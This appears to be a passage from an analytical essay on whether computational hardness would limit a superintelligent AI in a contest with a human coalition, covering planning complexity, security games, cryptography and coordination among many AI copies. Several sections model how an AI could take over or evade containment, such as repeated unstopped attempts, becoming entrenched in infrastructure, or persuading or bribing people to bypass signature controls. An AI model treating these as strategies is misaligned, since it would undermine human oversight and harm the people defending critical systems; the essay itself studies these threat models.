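The rows for 1.62ⁿ and 1.008ⁿ both describe manipulating an election with n candidates under the single transferable vote. The first is the worst-case bound, and the second is the measured average. So even when computing time grows exponentially, a planner with a million times more computing power may be able to solve much larger problems if typical instances are much easier than the worst ones.

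A million-fold lead in compute is plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or a million-fold in six years. If planning one step further ahead doubles the compute required, six years of growth would let a planner look about 20 steps further ahead, or a little over three more each year.

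Whether 20 extra steps are a lot depends on how far ahead the weaker planner can already look. They would triple a horizon of 10 steps but lengthen a horizon of 1,000 by only 2%. A team may be unable to add even one step. For the two-member team with two actions and two signals, going from horizon 4 to horizon 5 multiplies the number of joint policies by about four billion, so a million times more computing would not be enough.

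These figures assume that both planners use the same method, but a better method can help more than any realistic amount of extra hardware. Suppose one planner's method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and its rival's takes 2^(n/2). With about a trillion steps each, the first can handle n = 40 and the second n = 80. To catch up without changing its method, the first would need about a trillion times more computing power. Chess programs gained this kind of advantage from alpha–beta pruning, which skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, it lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computing.

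A theorem that rules out fast exact algorithms doesn't limit how much better one planner's heuristics can be than another's, which supports Aaronson's remark about better imperfect heuristics. Aaronson also makes the reverse point that even a proof that P = NP would not guarantee a robot uprising.

Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code optimisation. Specialised chips and careful programming can make the same algorithm run many times faster. This doesn't change how steeply running time grows with problem size n, but if it grows like n³, a thousandfold speedup allows problems ten times as large to be solved in the same time.

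Today's AI models can't always turn extra computing into better plans. Genewein and colleagues report that letting a model compute for longer soon stops improving its answers. They also say that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, where programs improved mainly by searching more selectively. They agree with the sceptics that scaling up computing alone is a poor way to attack NP-hard problems, but they don't agree that AI progress depends on it.

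### When a small edge decides a contest

A stronger planner's plans may have large consequences even if they are only slightly better. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the examples of an athlete who wins a race by a fraction of a second and a shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent, which would gain a great deal from routes that are 1% cheaper. Gwern also compares humans with cats. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet the difference let humans take over the planet. The comparison is loose, because elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans and did not become dominant.

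Chess has a formula for turning differences in strength into results. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Gwern's example pits the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. With a lead of 476 points, Komodo's expected score is about 0.94. If there were no draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best programs above 3600, which would raise the expected score to about 0.98. The comparison is rough, because programs get their ratings mainly by playing other programs.

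Neither the chess engine Komodo nor Magnus Carlsen can play perfect chess. Under the Elo formula, their expected scores against each other depend only on the difference between their ratings, not on how far both are from perfect play.

Small advantages also add up over a chess game, because a player has to avoid serious mistakes on every move. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A planner who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, while one who does so 98% of the time succeeds in 13%. An advantage can compound when a planner reinvests its gains. If two rivals start equal and one grows by 10% each round while the other grows by 5%, the first is about ten times as large after 50 rounds.

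Luck can hide an edge like Komodo's. Suppose a coin toss replaces the result of nine games in every ten. Komodo's expected score falls from 0.94 to

0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.544,

as if its lead had shrunk from 476 points to about 31. Without draws, it would now win only 58% of five-game matches. In a thousand-game match, though, the luck would mostly cancel out, and Komodo would come out ahead more than 99% of the time. Noise therefore protects the weaker side best when a few unpredictable events settle the contest, and hardly at all when the two sides meet in thousands of small, independent encounters.

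Starting with most of the resources also protects the weaker planner, but how much depends on the stakes. In the gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability, two sides play rounds in which the loser hands the winner one unit, until one side has everything. Suppose an AI starts with 10% of all the units and wins 55% of the rounds:

| AI's units at the start | Coalition's units at the start | Probability that the AI ends up with everything |
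|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 21% |
| 5 | 45 | 63% |
| 10 | 90 | 87% |

If the two sides were equally skilled, the AI would have a 10% chance of winning in every row. With small stakes, it survives long enough for its modest edge to overcome a nine-to-one disadvantage, whereas an early run of bad luck usually eliminates it when the stakes are large.

The coalition does much better if it can use all its resources at once. In 1916 Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. In this model, a side's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force with 10% of all the units would need each of them to be 81 times as effective as an enemy unit to break even, which is far more than a 55% edge in each round.

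Neither model is a forecast, but their results differ because a coalition's larger resources protect it much better if its members commit them together and early than if they use them piecemeal in a long series of small disputes. Committing them this way is difficult when each ally would rather rely on the others' contributions.

### Problems that stay hard in practice

Gwern's reply doesn't show that every practical problem has a good shortcut. Around 2016, in an online discussion of the essay, the commenter lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, objected that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. The examples included predicting chaotic systems, scheduling an airline's flights for maximum profit, finding bugs in software and working out who would win from a random Go position. The commenter thought it quite possible that a quantum computer made from the whole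 galaxy could not solve the Go problem before the heat death of the universe.

Some items on the list now look easier than they did. Naam and the commenter both gave protein folding as a hard problem, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. Genewein and colleagues mention a more recent case, in which OpenAI's AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Neither result solves the general problem, but both show that the lack of a good method today is only weak evidence that a stronger planner won't find one for the cases it cares about.

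The two camps partly agree. Naam accepts that people could build digital minds that reason as well as humans or better, and that this would be "a pretty tremendous thing". But he expects building them to be harder than many people predict, and doubts that they would improve themselves explosively. The complexity theorist expects a superintelligence to dominate humans even on hard problems, because people find those problems hard too. Gwern accepts that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence wouldn't be either.

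The commenter also suggested thinking of a superhuman AI as a very fast human, because people with enough time, pencils and paper could follow any of its computations. Gwern replied that this is of little use to anyone trying to control the AI. If people were a million times slower, following one second of its thinking would take them more than eleven days.

Genewein and colleagues say that to predict what a superintelligence can't do, researchers would need to identify problems that are hard to solve and have no good approximate solutions. Theorists have proved results of this kind for POMDPs, but only in the worst case. For many other problems, there may be no way to know how good an approximation is possible without finding one and running it. Even if no method can guarantee a good plan, one planner's plans may be much better than another's on the instances that come up.

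A hard problem can leave a stronger planner with almost no advantage when partial progress is worthless and both sides are far from succeeding. Guessing an encryption key is close to such a case. AES, a standard encryption method, has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A computer that tries a trillion keys a second for a year has about one chance in 10¹⁹ of finding the right one. A computer a million times faster has about one chance in 10¹³, so for practical purposes both fail.

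Gwern conceded that an AI could not find an AES key this way, but pointed out that it could steal the message before encryption, for example by hacking a laptop or analysing the sound of a keyboard. The commenter responded by imagining two people with purpose-built devices that can only edit and encrypt text, joined by a wire. An AI would then have to break the encryption or get physical access to a device. Gwern doubted that people would build such devices without mistakes or keep intruders away from them. The commenter thought that limiting the AI to attacks people know how to guard against was already an achievement.

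## Does intractability hurt attackers and defenders equally?

Attackers and defenders are subject to the same theorems, but they often have different problems to solve. For example, when a slow computer and a fast one both fail to guess an AES key, the people who encrypted the message get what they wanted. The differences depend on who has to commit first, who knows the other side's plan, who chooses the problem instance, and who does well if nobody finds a good plan.

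### Who has to commit first

Suppose two guards without a radio protect a site from one intruder. All three act five times, choosing between two actions each time, and hear one of two signals after each step. The guards write their instructions in advance, and the intruder steals a copy. The intruder can then work backwards through every sequence of actions it might take and signals it might hear, a tree with 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 decision points. The guards had 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, joint policies to choose from. To find out how well any one of them protects the site, the guards would have to solve the intruder's 341-point problem.

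A defence has to hold against every attack, while an attack only has to beat the defence in place. If π is the defenders' joint policy and ρ is the attackers' policy, the two sides face these questions over a short horizon:

| Who plans | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker who knows the defence | Given π, is there a ρ that beats it? | PSPACE-complete |
| An attacking team that knows the defence | Given π, is there a ρ that beats it? | NEXP-complete |
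| A defending team facing one attacker | Is there a π that holds against every ρ? | NEXP-hard, at most NEXP with an NP oracle |
| A defending team facing an equally large attacking team | Is there a π that holds against every ρ? | complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |

The results for attackers assume that the defence is short enough to write into the model. If each guard's instructions fill a table with a billion entries, an attacker who steals a copy needs a long time just to read it.

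Much of the gap between a lone attacker and a defending team comes from the defenders' private information, not the order of moves. Comparing two teams of equal size is fairer, but nobody has proved that the defenders' complexity class is then strictly larger than the attackers'. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's hardness proof doesn't cover a lone attacker, so the third row gives only a range.

Moving second favours attackers when defences are slow to change, like walls, laws or software on millions of devices. Defenders gain the advantage if they can detect an attack early and respond to it. An intrusion with ten steps, each with a 20% chance of raising the alarm, goes unnoticed only about 11% of the time. Once the alarm sounds, the defenders can plan against one attack instead of every possible attack. People can also move second against an AI, as Pelrine did when he beat KataGo.

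### When committing first costs nothing

The guards in these theorems act deterministically, so an intruder who has their instructions knows what each guard will do after any sequence of signals. Defenders can often do better by randomizing their actions.

Suppose one patrol has to protect two warehouses. A thief can take goods worth €3 million from warehouse A or €2 million from warehouse B, but gets nothing if the patrol is there. If the patrol always guards A, the thief robs B and the owner loses €2 million. If it guards A with probability p, the thief can expect €3(1 − p) million from A and €2p million from B. These are equal at p = 0.6, which reduces the owner's average loss to €1.2 million. The owner could publish these odds, because knowing them doesn't help the thief.

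Committing first can help when the two sides' interests partly overlap. If a fare costs €3 and the fine for not paying is €30, paying is cheaper on average when passengers know that the transit company checks slightly more than 10% of them. Without that commitment, the company would be tempted to stop checking once everyone paid. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that, in a two-player game, a leader who commits to the best probabilities for its actions does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

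Game theorists call this arrangement, in which one side commits and the other replies, a Stackelberg game. In a separate 2006 paper, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the best odds to announce are easy to compute for two players with a known payoff table. For each possible reply, a linear program finds the leader's best odds among those that make the follower prefer that reply, and the leader uses whichever of these does best. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game is PPAD-complete, so committing first can make the computation easier. But finding the best odds becomes NP-hard with three players, or when the leader doesn't know which of several types of opponent it faces.

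Security games are Stackelberg games in which a defender spreads limited protection over many targets. Ten patrols can cover 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, so a full payoff table would be enormous. However, an attacker who strikes only one target cares only about the chance that a patrol is there. The defender therefore needs just 100 probabilities that add up to at most 10. Dmytro Korzhyk, Conitzer and Ronald Parr worked out in 2010 when this shortcut is enough:

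| Targets that one unit covers at a time | Interchangeable units | Units that can cover different targets |
|---|---|---|
| One | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Two, such as an outbound and a return flight | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When each air marshal covers three flights, it is hard to determine which coverage probabilities the marshals can achieve. If each marshal must fly one trio from a permitted list, deciding whether n/3 marshals can cover all n flights at once is the same NP-complete problem as placing relief organisations in trios. The marshals can stop every attack exactly when such coverage is possible, so anyone who could compute their best commitment could also solve that problem.

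Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this approach in 2007. A program called ARMOR, from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, randomised the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. It allowed for several types of attacker, which makes the general problem NP-hard, but the airport's instances were small enough to solve. Attacks on airports are so rare that it would be very hard to measure how many the program prevented.

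These models don't allow an attacker to strike many targets at once, as an AI might. In 2011 Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr showed that finding the defender's best commitment against such an attacker is NP-hard, even in a simple model where finding a Nash equilibrium takes polynomial time. The models also assume that somebody can list every target and its value, and that the attacker makes one choice. In a long conflict, the defenders would again have to plan over histories.

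### Who knows the other's plan

The warehouse owner can publish the odds but not tonight's roster. A thief who knows where the patrol is will always rob the other warehouse, and will take

0.6 × €2 million + 0.4 × €3 million = €2.4 million

on average. That is worse for the owner than openly guarding A every night. Randomising therefore helps only if the result stays secret, but there is very little to keep secret, just a single yes/no choice each night. Auguste Kerckhoffs recommended something similar for military codes in 1883, when he argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

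An attacker who can watch a defence for months before striking usually has the advantage of knowing more about the other side's plan. Defenders have the advantage when they know their own systems better than the attacker does. If a network has 10 real servers and 90 decoys that look just like them, an attacker who picks one at random has a 90% chance of touching a decoy and raising the alarm.

A coalition may struggle to keep its plans secret because so many people need to know them. If 50 officials each have a 2% chance of leaking a plan, it stays secret only 36% of the time. A single AI model might not need to share its plans with anyone, but someone could copy the model. A coalition with a copy could practise against it, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

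### Who chooses the instance

A worst-case result matters much more if an opponent can choose the instance. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to attack programs through their hash tables, which file each item under a short code computed from its contents. Items normally spread over many codes, so looking one up is quick. If an attacker sends 100,000 items that all have the same code, a simple program compares each new item with all the earlier ones, which takes about 5 billion comparisons. Crosby and Wallach used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem to make Bro, a program that monitors networks for intruders, miss up to 71% of the traffic. Defenders can prevent this by choosing the rule for computing codes at random and keeping it secret.

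Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved in 2005 that, if P ≠ NP, an opponent of any fast program for an NP-complete problem can find instances the program gets wrong. Suppose a defender uses such a program to decide whether formulas have solutions. The attacker expresses the question "Is there a solvable formula of size n that this program calls unsolvable?" as a formula, then uses the program to search for a solution. If the search succeeds, the solution describes a formula the program gets wrong. If the program fails during the search, the attacker can use the formula it failed on. The attacker needs to know the program and have more computing time than it uses, and the proof guarantees success for infinitely many sizes but not for every size. So a heuristic that works well on ordinary instances may be a poor defence against an opponent who has studied it.

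Defenders can also choose their instances, because they often design what they defend. They can remove unnecessary connections from a network, give each ally a separate sector, or pick larger cryptographic keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that doubling the key size would restore the security that HAWK lost to Claude's attack, but would also remove much of what made the scheme attractive. Designers therefore have the advantage if the system remains practical with a large safety margin, but attackers have it if the defenders inherited a sprawling system and the attackers can pick its weakest part.

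### Who does well if nobody finds a good plan

If neither side finds a good plan, the result depends on what happens by default. A coalition that already controls the power stations, courts and armies is hurt less by a stalemate than an AI trying to take them over.

This advantage shrinks if the challenger can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
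|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

An AI that could make 500 attempts without being stopped would probably succeed, even with poor plans. Defenders who can make every failure set the attacker back, or learn from it, keep their advantage for longer.

The default can also favour the challenger. If hospitals and power grids already depend on an AI, it stays in place unless the coalition finds a good plan to remove it. The default also favours the challenger when a defence lapses unless its members keep agreeing to it. For most of their history, the European Union's economic sanctions on Russia have needed unanimous renewal every six months, which allowed a single government to threaten to end them. The North Atlantic Treaty has no expiry date, so the alliance survives a year in which its members can't agree on anything.

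### Hard problems with a key

Cryptographers design problems that are easy for anyone with the key and, as far as they know, hard for everyone else. A toy version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, starts with two prime numbers, 5 and 11. Their owner publishes the product, 55, and the number 3. To send the message 8, anyone can cube it to get 512, divide by 55, and send the remainder, 17. To read the message, the owner raises 17 to the 27th power, divides by 55, and gets the remainder 8.

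27 works because 3 × 27 = 81 is one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can find 27. Real RSA commonly uses a product with 617 digits. Multiplying the two primes by the method taught in school takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, while breaking the encryption would take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

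The owner of an RSA key knows a secret the attacker doesn't, chose the size of the problem, and wins if nobody solves it. But the owner still has to commit first, because the encryption on a message can't be improved once it is sent, and anyone who copied the message can wait for a better way to break it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes this strategy, known as "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already using it.

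The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is to add the years a secret has to last to the years it will take to replace the encryption. If the total exceeds the time until someone can break the old encryption, some secrets will come out too early. If medical records must stay private for 25 years and the replacement takes 8, the old encryption has to stay unbroken for 33 years.

Nobody has proved that RSA or any other public-key method is secure. These methods need a problem that is easy in one direction, hard in the other, and easy both ways with a key. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that people have found only a handful of such problems and have not studied them enough to rule out better attacks. Ciphers like AES, in which both parties share a secret key, don't need such a problem, so their designers can make them as messy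 as they like, which leaves an attacker less structure to exploit.

The AI-found weaknesses of 2026 broadly fit that distinction. HAWK, a public-key signature scheme, had withstood two years of expert review when Claude found a hidden symmetry that halved its effective key length. Anthropic reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Claude also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and the victim would first have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

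In late November, Anthropic published an AI-found attack on two new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that an independent review group estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. At the time, no outside mathematicians had checked the proofs. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes one independent researcher who found the result surprising "as a theoretical matter".

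A more worrying announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses don't affect the new standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They did not publish their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, whereas an executive order from June had given US agencies until 2035 to finish.

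The companies told the government first, which gave defenders time to act. An attacker who made the same discoveries, or stole them, would have had that time instead. The review group recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems that can replace a broken method quickly. Quick replacement protects only messages sent afterward, while combining methods also helps protect messages that someone has already copied, because the attacker has to break every method used.

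### Building obstacles out of hard problems

Pebblebed's essay proposes putting hard problems in an AI's way, beyond those it would meet anyway, but does not give a detailed scheme. Its main aim is to hold arguments about AI safety to a more technical standard. A hard problem works as a barrier only if it is hard in the typical case, its implementation is sound, and the AI has no way around it.

An NP-complete problem may not stop an attacker, because the particular instances the attacker faces may be easy. One of the essay's examples is packing a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption method based on a simpler packing problem, also NP-complete, of finding which numbers from a list add up to a given total. But the method could use only instances with a hidden structure that made them easy for the key holder, and in 1982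 Adi Shamir found a fast attack that exploited this structure. Anyone who wants to use a planning problem as an obstacle to an AI would need evidence that the instances it would meet are hard, and so far there is very little.

Naturally occurring hard problems have no secret key that makes them easy for one side. They hinder people as much as the AI, unless the default outcome already favours people. A hard planning problem may hinder a coalition that needs to coordinate a response more than an opponent who only needs to disrupt that response.

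A mistake in the software can let an attacker break encryption without solving the hard problem behind it. Anthropic says Claude found programming mistakes of this kind in several major cryptographic libraries before it found the weakness in HAWK. Exploiting them required no advance in mathematics. Careful checking, perhaps with help from AI models, can reduce the number of such mistakes, but defenders have to find them before attackers do.

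The hardest condition to meet is that the AI must have no way around the problem. If relief drivers obey only orders with a valid digital signature, an AI that can't forge the signature might still persuade the dispatcher to sign a bad order, bribe a driver or block the road. Gwern gives similar examples in which an attacker steals a message before it is encrypted. Cryptography can keep a message secret and show which key signed an order, but it can't ensure that the person with the key makes a good decision.

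Pebblebed's proposal is therefore more convincing for protecting particular messages and commands than for containing an AI as a whole. That narrower use could still make a coalition's planning much easier, because encrypted channels let allies pool their observations without revealing them to their opponent.

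## Does a system of many copies face the hardness of planning in a team?

An AI that acts through many copies also has to pool what the copies observe. Each copy runs with its own context, the text and data it has received so far. Suppose one copy is reading server logs in Oslo while another negotiates with a supplier in Lima. They have the same weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and perhaps the same goals, but neither sees what the other sees, so in planning terms they are a team in a Dec-POMDP.

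Identical goals and weights don't make this problem easier in the worst case. The theorem that planning for a team is NEXP-complete already assumes a shared goal and allows a single planner to write every policy. The difficulty comes from private information, so it goes away only if the copies know more of what the others know.

### What free messages change

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows how the complexity of planning for a team depends on what its members can observe and the penalty for communicating. Each entry in the table is the complexity class for which the problem is complete over a short horizon.

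| Messages | Every member sees the full state | Only their combined observations reveal the state | Even combined observations leave it uncertain | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| At a price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

When messages are free, the team is equivalent to a single planner, which faces an MDP in the second column and a POMDP in the third. The proof first shows that a team never does worse when its members report everything they observe. A member who receives every observation can work out what the others would have said under any other messaging rule, so the team can still act as it would have under that rule. Once every member has all the observations, choosing one action per member is the same as having one planner choose a combined action.

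This requires every message to arrive instantly and without errors, and all members to know that messages do. The size of an instance also includes a table with an entry for every combination of the members' actions. Ten copies with ten possible actions each have ten billion combinations. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of that table may therefore still be useless for a large group, unless the copies' tasks are mostly separate.

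### Two copies and a tiger

The two-person tiger problem, with two copies now standing at the doors, shows how much sharing can be worth. In the standard version, which Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, a copy that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and the pair scores as follows at each step:

| What the copies do | Points for the pair |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
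| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

As *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* explains, the tiger and treasure are placed at random again whenever a door opens, and the copies don't notice whether the tiger has attacked them.

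With two steps, the copies should listen first. If each then opened the door that its own signal favoured, they would open different doors about a quarter of the time and lose 12.2 points on average. It is better to listen again, for a total of −4. If they can tell each other what they heard, their signals agree 74.5% of the time, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. They can open a door together if they agree and listen again otherwise, which gives

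−2 + 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 ≈ 10.8.

In the next table, the best totals without sharing come from *MAA* (2012), which presents the search algorithm mentioned earlier, and *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014). The totals with sharing can be calculated from the payoffs by working backwards.

| Steps | Never share | Share everything one step late | Share everything at once |
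|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 22.7 |

With three steps and no sharing, each copy listens twice and opens a door only if its two signals match. With instant sharing, the copies also listen twice, but then follow the majority of all four signals. A fourth step slightly hurts the pair that doesn't share, because the penalty for another action outweighs what they gain from it. It helps the sharing pair a lot, because they can often open a door at the second step and still have time to try for another treasure.

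A computer can find all of these plans quickly, so the columns differ because of missing information, not because the plans are hard to compute. On large problems, copies that can't share information both lack information and face a plan that is hard to compute.

### When messages have a price

In practice, sending messages usually carries a penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, list three sources: bandwidth, the work of computing what to say, and the risk of revealing information to competitors. They find that allowing messages with a penalty leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged, because the penalty may be so high that the team does better by never communicating. The team's problem is then the same as if it had no messages.

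If talking carries a moderate penalty, the team has to decide when it is worthwhile. Suppose the two copies have three steps and, just before the last step, can exchange everything they have heard. If either copy asks for the exchange, the pair loses 8 points once.

| When they exchange signals | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Never | 5.2 |
| Always | 5.0 |
| Only if at least one copy has heard conflicting signals | 6.3 |

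Under the third rule, each copy can also learn from silence that the other's two signals matched. A copy's rule for when to talk therefore has to fit with the other copy's rule, just like its rule for when to open a door. Goldman and Zilberstein make this connection between talking and acting exact by showing how to rewrite messages as ordinary actions that the other member can observe.

Tambe had earlier designed a program called STEAM that uses a simple test for whether to announce that the team has reached its goal. It sends the message if

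τ · C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that some members would otherwise carry on without knowing, C_mt is the cost of that mistake, and C_c is the cost of the message. With a 10% chance of a 50-point mistake, the message is worth up to 5 points. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a significant range of settings. Their own more exact test considers every possible sequence of states and observations. For 10 states, 16 combined observations and 10 steps, there can be about 10²² sequences, just to decide on one announcement.

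The best message to send also depends on the penalty for sending it. If the members' combined observations reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty, Goldman and Zilberstein prove that no message is better than the sender's raw observations. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, two robots trying to meet on a grid might do better to send only one coordinate, or their distance from a landmark. AI copies likewise have to choose between sharing their full contexts and sending summaries, which can omit a detail that another copy needs.

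Delays in sharing information cause a further problem. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, distinguish teams that share everything immediately, after a delay of k steps, once every k steps, or never. They explain that a lone planner can work backwards because its prospects depend on what it believes now, whatever rules it followed to get there. A team member can't simply do the same, because its prospects also depend on what the others know and will do, which it can judge only from their past and future policies. For example, if a delivery truck hasn't arrived, a copy needs to know whether the copy in charge of the truck would have waited for a flooded road to clear or taken a detour.

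### Planning from what everyone knows

Copies can use whatever information they share to simplify their planning. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only what all members know. The best action for a member may depend on that member's private information, so the coordinator gives each member a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the member might privately know.

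Their example has two members who each choose once between two actions. Both see a shared yes/no signal, and each also sees a private one. A member's strategy must cover four combinations of signals, so each member has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 256. Once the shared signal is fixed, each member has four prescriptions, so the pair has 16. The coordinator can find the best pair of prescriptions for "yes" and for "no" separately, so it compares 16 + 16 = 32 pairs of prescriptions instead of 256 pairs of strategies.

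Over many steps, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP in which each "action" is a set of prescriptions. The team therefore counts as one planner again, but one that may have an enormous number of options. Suppose two members each have two actions, hear one of two signals per step, and share everything k steps late. Each member then has 2ᵏ possible private histories and 2 to the power of 2ᵏ possible prescriptions. The coordinator chooses among 16 pairs of prescriptions with a delay of one step, 65,536 with a delay of three, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with a delay of five.

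Short delays do not always make the problem easy, either. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that a simple decision problem for two members with private information is NP-hard, even if one member has only two options and the other has three. In that problem, the number of signals can grow with the instance, unlike in the example with two signals.

The method suits copies well because nobody has to act as the coordinator. Every member can calculate the coordinator's choice from the shared information, as long as they all use the same procedure and break ties the same way. Copies of one program can do this easily if they have the same record. A human alliance would need a common rulebook and staff who apply it identically.

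### What copies gain over human partners

Copies resemble the cooperative team in the theorems much more closely than most human coalitions do. Goldman and Zilberstein note that members of a cooperative system can usually share everything while planning, even if they can't talk much while acting. One copy could write a joint policy and start all the others with it in their contexts. Governments, by contrast, often hide their plans from their allies, and they may have to renegotiate a plan when a minister changes.

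A copy can also predict its partners unusually well. It could find out what another copy would do in a situation by running the same model on that situation. But it first has to know the other copy's context. If ten yes/no facts about that context are unknown, there are 1,024 possible contexts, and the other copy may act differently in each.

Being alike also has a drawback when copies need to do different jobs. Copies that reason identically from the same information may all choose the same job. If ten copies instead each choose one of ten jobs at random, they leave about a third of the jobs undone on average. Giving each copy a number in advance that determines its job solves this, and it is easier to arrange than a division of labour among allies who all want the best job.

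If the copies have the same goal, they also have nothing to bargain over. The loss in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem arises because a buyer and a seller can benefit from misreporting their valuations. Copies with one shared reward have no such incentive. A copy also gains nothing by leaving the work to others if it values the joint result exactly as they do. These are large advantages over a human coalition, but the NEXP-completeness theorem already assumes a shared reward, so they do not avoid the worst-case hardness it proves.

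### Attention, shared mistakes and the remaining POMDP

A single planner in these models takes in all its observations without effort, but a copy has to read its messages. If 1,000 copies each write 100 words per step and everyone reads everything, each copy has to read almost 100,000 words per step, and the group reads about 100 million. With ten times as many copies, the group would have to read about a hundred times as much.

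A hierarchy reduces how much each member of the group has to read. With one manager for every ten copies, one for every ten managers and one at the top, nobody has to read more than ten reports at a time. But information then takes three steps to reach the top and three more to come back down, which adds delay, and detail is lost if somebody shortens it along the way. Human organisations make the same trade-off. AI models can read far faster than people, so they can probably share more before the amount of reading becomes a problem, but they don't avoid it.

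Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, since they have the same weights and training. If n copies each estimate a quantity, and any two copies' errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth about ten independent estimators, and no number of such copies can do better than that. An alliance whose members have different sensors, training and sources might learn more from far fewer people.

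In the tiger problem, though, correlated errors can help as well as harm. Suppose both copies always hear the same thing, right or wrong. Each then knows what the other heard without a message, so they can open a door together after listening once. If they can't talk, their best total reward over two steps rises from −4 to 7.5. If they can talk freely, it falls from 10.8 to 7.5, because the second copy no longer adds information.

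Even if the copies share information perfectly, they still face the lone planner's PSPACE-complete problem when their combined observations leave part of the state uncertain. Pooling observations from many places might make typical instances easier by reducing that uncertainty, though an opponent who hides its intentions would reduce this benefit.

### One agent or many minds?

Several writers expect groups of copies to behave much like one agent. In 2010 Carl Shulman argued that if people could copy software emulations of human brains, evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "copy clans" of nearly identical programs that share a goal and so would avoid the coordination problems caused by differing goals. In 2019 Wei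 Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, suggested that even AIs with different goals might coordinate easily by merging, for example by combining their goals into one.

These arguments are mainly about what the copies want. Copies that act as one agent because they share goals can still be a team in a Dec-POMDP, because they may observe different things. Bostrom's own account of collective superintelligence allows for this. He expects a system of many smaller minds to excel at problems that divide easily into parts, which are also the problems where, according to the theory of teams, the difficulty of planning falls most.

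Goedecke doubts that copies will share goals. He expects many copies to run in parallel, because hardware limits the size of a single model but makes it cheap to run many instances. If each instance pursues its own task, they can all defect and end up worse off, as people can. In his view, copies would avoid this only if they shared an identity and couldn't imagine having separate goals. Developers might be able to train such a model, but he suspects it would be vulnerable to an impostor posing as another copy.

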